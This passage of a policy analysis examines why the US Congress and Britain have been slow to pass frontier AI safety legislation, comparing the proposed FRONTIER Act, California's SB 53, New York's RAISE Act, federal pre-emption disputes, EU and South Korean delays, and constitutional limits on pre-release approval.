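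The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as possible use by a foreign army. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

#### The defence bill

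*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it is a convenient place to attach other measures. The version that became law in December 2025 includes a framework for assessing AI models, but the framework concerns the military's use of AI, not commercial releases.

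The newest House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. It has nine divisions, including one on forests and one on water projects, but none on AI. The section headings in its procurement and research titles include no test for commercial frontier models. The closest is a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The bill could still contain such a test elsewhere, since it ends with a division called "Other Matters" for items that fit nowhere else.

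In an earlier draft of the defense bill, the House Armed Services Committee proposed an AI incident reporting programme for the Defense Department. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the bill (Ashley Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Such an exemption could let rival developers coordinate on safety without breaking competition law, but it would not create a procedure for assessing AI risk.

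### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

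Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

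New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

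In California and New York, developers still assess their own models, and no state official tests the models or approves their release. The laws mainly require developers to make a written promise to the public and let the attorney general punish a company that breaks it. The FRONTIER Act would require more, but the California duties already apply to most leading American developers.

### The dispute over overriding state law

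Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Technology companies want one national standard instead of up to 50 state ones. Many state legislators and safety groups fear that Congress would replace existing protections with weak ones or simply remove them.

Congress has tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a tax and spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Supporters then tried to add the measure to the defence bill. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block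 State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), and the final text left it out.

Trump signed an executive order that December to discourage state regulation, partly through lawsuits. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of government involved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans need some Democratic votes.

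Obernolte and Trahan proposed national duties on frontier developers in return for limits on the states. Their June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Carson's group also published a letter from more than 200 legislators in 42 states opposing any federal override, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

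The FRONTIER Act narrows the override. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal duties. This answers much of the objection to the June draft, because the bill blocks states mainly in areas where it creates its own duties. States would still lose the ability to respond if those duties proved too weak.

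Congress could set minimum federal duties without overriding state law by letting states add to them, as it has in some areas of environmental law. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. But many supporters of a federal bill want it mainly because it would limit the states, so removing the override might win Democratic votes and lose Republican ones.

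### Delays elsewhere

#### Britain

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers delayed the bill several times. In 2025 they decided to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which tied rules for a handful of developers to a bitter dispute between technology companies and artists. They also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed foreign regulation of American companies.

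The clause ministers proposed in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might give them some of the missing powers more quickly. But it would not replace a frontier AI bill unless it specified which models officials should test, what counts as an unacceptable result and how a company could appeal.

#### The European Union

The Commission asked European standards bodies to write detailed technical standards under the AI Act for high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and were still working well into 2026. Without the standards, companies would have had to comply with general legal requirements before they knew the accepted way to do so.

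In 2026 the EU therefore delayed parts of the Act. It moved the rules for high-risk uses back 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products such as machinery back a year, to August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule in August 2026. For frontier models, the Code of Practice already covered much of what standards would have covered.

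#### South Korea

South Korea passed its law but delayed the fines, which gives companies time to learn the rules and officials time to find problems in them before anyone pays a penalty. The fines are so small that, for frontier models, the delay matters less than whether the ministry uses its other powers.

### Legal limits on approval before release

American law makes it difficult for a president to require approval of new AI models without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. An agency that claimed a licensing power under an old law would also have to contend with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.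 Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain their decision, and courts can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary. There are exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from these procedures and from ordinary court review, which gives officials who want to act quickly a reason to use export law. The FRONTIER Act would put its detailed rules through the normal process.

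Congress could create a licensing system by statute, as it has for new medicines and aircraft. The main uncertainty is whether such a system would violate the First Amendment, because courts are very suspicious of any law that requires official permission before someone speaks or publishes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to a model's weights or its answers. The government would have a better case for restricting a model because it can break into computers than because it is persuasive, since a rule about hacking concerns what software does, while a rule about persuasion comes close to judging ideas.

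Procedure also affects the result. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period and to bear the burden of proof, and it required prompt court review. If judges applied the same standard to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would do fairly well on the burden of proof but could fail on prompt court review. The Fifth Amendment also normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property, though in a real emergency the hearing can come soon afterwards.

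Requiring companies to publish information also carries some legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies. A duty to report incidents confidentially to an agency should be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about risk.

None of this accounts for Britain, where Parliament could require approval before release by passing an ordinary law.

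### Which explanations fit

Uncertainty about how to measure AI risk, the usual reason for legislating slowly, is a poor explanation for why the EU, South Korea and California have legislated while Britain and the US Congress have not. Evaluators everywhere face the same difficulties with tests. The uncertainty has affected what the laws contain, and most of them make developers explain their own methods because legislators did not know which scores to require.

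Scarce expertise is an even weaker explanation. Britain's institute has far more technical staff than the EU's model evaluation unit, yet the EU has a frontier AI law and Britain does not. A shortage of experts limits how well officials can enforce a law and could make legislators reluctant to pass one, but it has not determined which governments have done so.

Fear of losing to competitors has had a clearer effect. It was a main argument for the American attempts to block state laws, and it contributed to the British delay and to pressure for softer rules in Europe. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI expects AI systems that speed up AI research to increase the pressure on both companies and countries. But South Korea passed a law even though it wants to be a leading AI power. Competition seems to influence how strict a law is and when it takes effect more than whether one exists.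 Competition is also a weak reason to avoid disclosure duties in the United States, because leading developers already have similar duties in California and Europe.

Classified criteria can explain only a small part of why US legislation is incomplete. Congress had failed to pass a frontier AI law for years before Trump ordered a secret benchmark in June 2026. Congress regularly legislates on secret matters, using classified annexes and closed committee sessions, so a statute could keep the hacking tasks secret and make the rest of the procedure public.

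Slow standards bodies explain Europe's delay in regulating high-risk uses, but not why Britain and the United States have no frontier law. The EU's Code of Practice also suggests that a government can use expert guidance before formal standards are finished.

The dispute between federal and state power is probably the largest obstacle to legislation specific to the United States. It has turned a question about testing a few models into one about who may regulate a whole industry, and it helped defeat federal proposals in 2025. Britain has no close equivalent, so the dispute cannot be a general explanation for incomplete legislation.

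The most important cause that Britain and the United States share may be that their executives benefit from discretion. By July 2026 American officials could influence a model's release without proving anything to a court, and the FRONTIER Act would take away some of that freedom. British ministers can direct their institute without a statute, and their October clause would give them broad powers with few stated limits. The European Commission has the opposite incentive, because it has little power over AI companies without legislation. This explanation is an inference from each executive's interests. There is no public evidence that the White House blocked the FRONTIER Act, and the administration did ask Congress for a national law, though one with different priorities.

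Timing also mattered. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and European legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they could add rules for general-purpose models to it. Congress and the British government had no comparable bill, which is partly why supporters of AI rules keep trying to attach them to defence and cybersecurity legislation.

### The case for waiting

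Legislators who set rules early may choose the wrong ones. A law can take years to amend, while developers release new models every few months. The EU's compute threshold, for example, already needed a review in 2026. A badly designed test could also give false reassurance or impose costs that only the largest developers can afford.

At a congressional hearing in 2025, Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued against rushing to regulate. "We need to get it right," he said, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California offers some support for this view. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and commissioned expert advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which was less strict, relied more on disclosure and drew less opposition.

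California's delay lasted a year and ended in a law. Waiting is harder to justify without a deadline or a plan to learn something in the meantime. A more careful version, drafted as a statute by former Trump adviser Dean Ball, is the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which combined a three-year national "learning period" with immediate transparency duties for frontier developers. Even this proposal for restraint did not postpone disclosure, which provides much of the evidence legislators would need to write better rules later.

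The danger of fixing a threshold too early does not apply equally to the rest of an assessment procedure. A legislature could decide now that:

- developers must report serious incidents to a named body within a fixed time;
- officials must give a developer their evidence when they restrict its model;
- an emergency restriction expires unless officials justify it again;
- an independent person hears appeals;
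- officials publish a summary of each decision, without details that would help attackers.

None of these rules requires knowing how many hacking tasks a dangerous model can complete. The FRONTIER Act follows this approach in part by leaving the minimum content of safety frameworks to regulations, which are due within 180 days and subject to yearly review.

Procedural rules can be wrong too. Reporting duties may produce a lot of paperwork that nobody reads, and a licensed auditor may approve whatever its client does. Legislators may also treat a disclosure law as sufficient and never set a limit on risk. They can reduce these dangers by setting a fixed review date or making the law expire unless they renew it, which would force them to return to the subject once they have a few years of evidence.

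The US government has intervened in decisions about releasing AI models even while legislation is delayed. In 2026, officials used export law and private requests because they had no procedure designed for frontier models. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI objects that such improvised powers give the affected company no due process, and it calls for legislation as soon as possible. Even a company that dislikes regulation could reasonably prefer a statute with deadlines and an appeals process over an unpublished standard that officials can change overnight.
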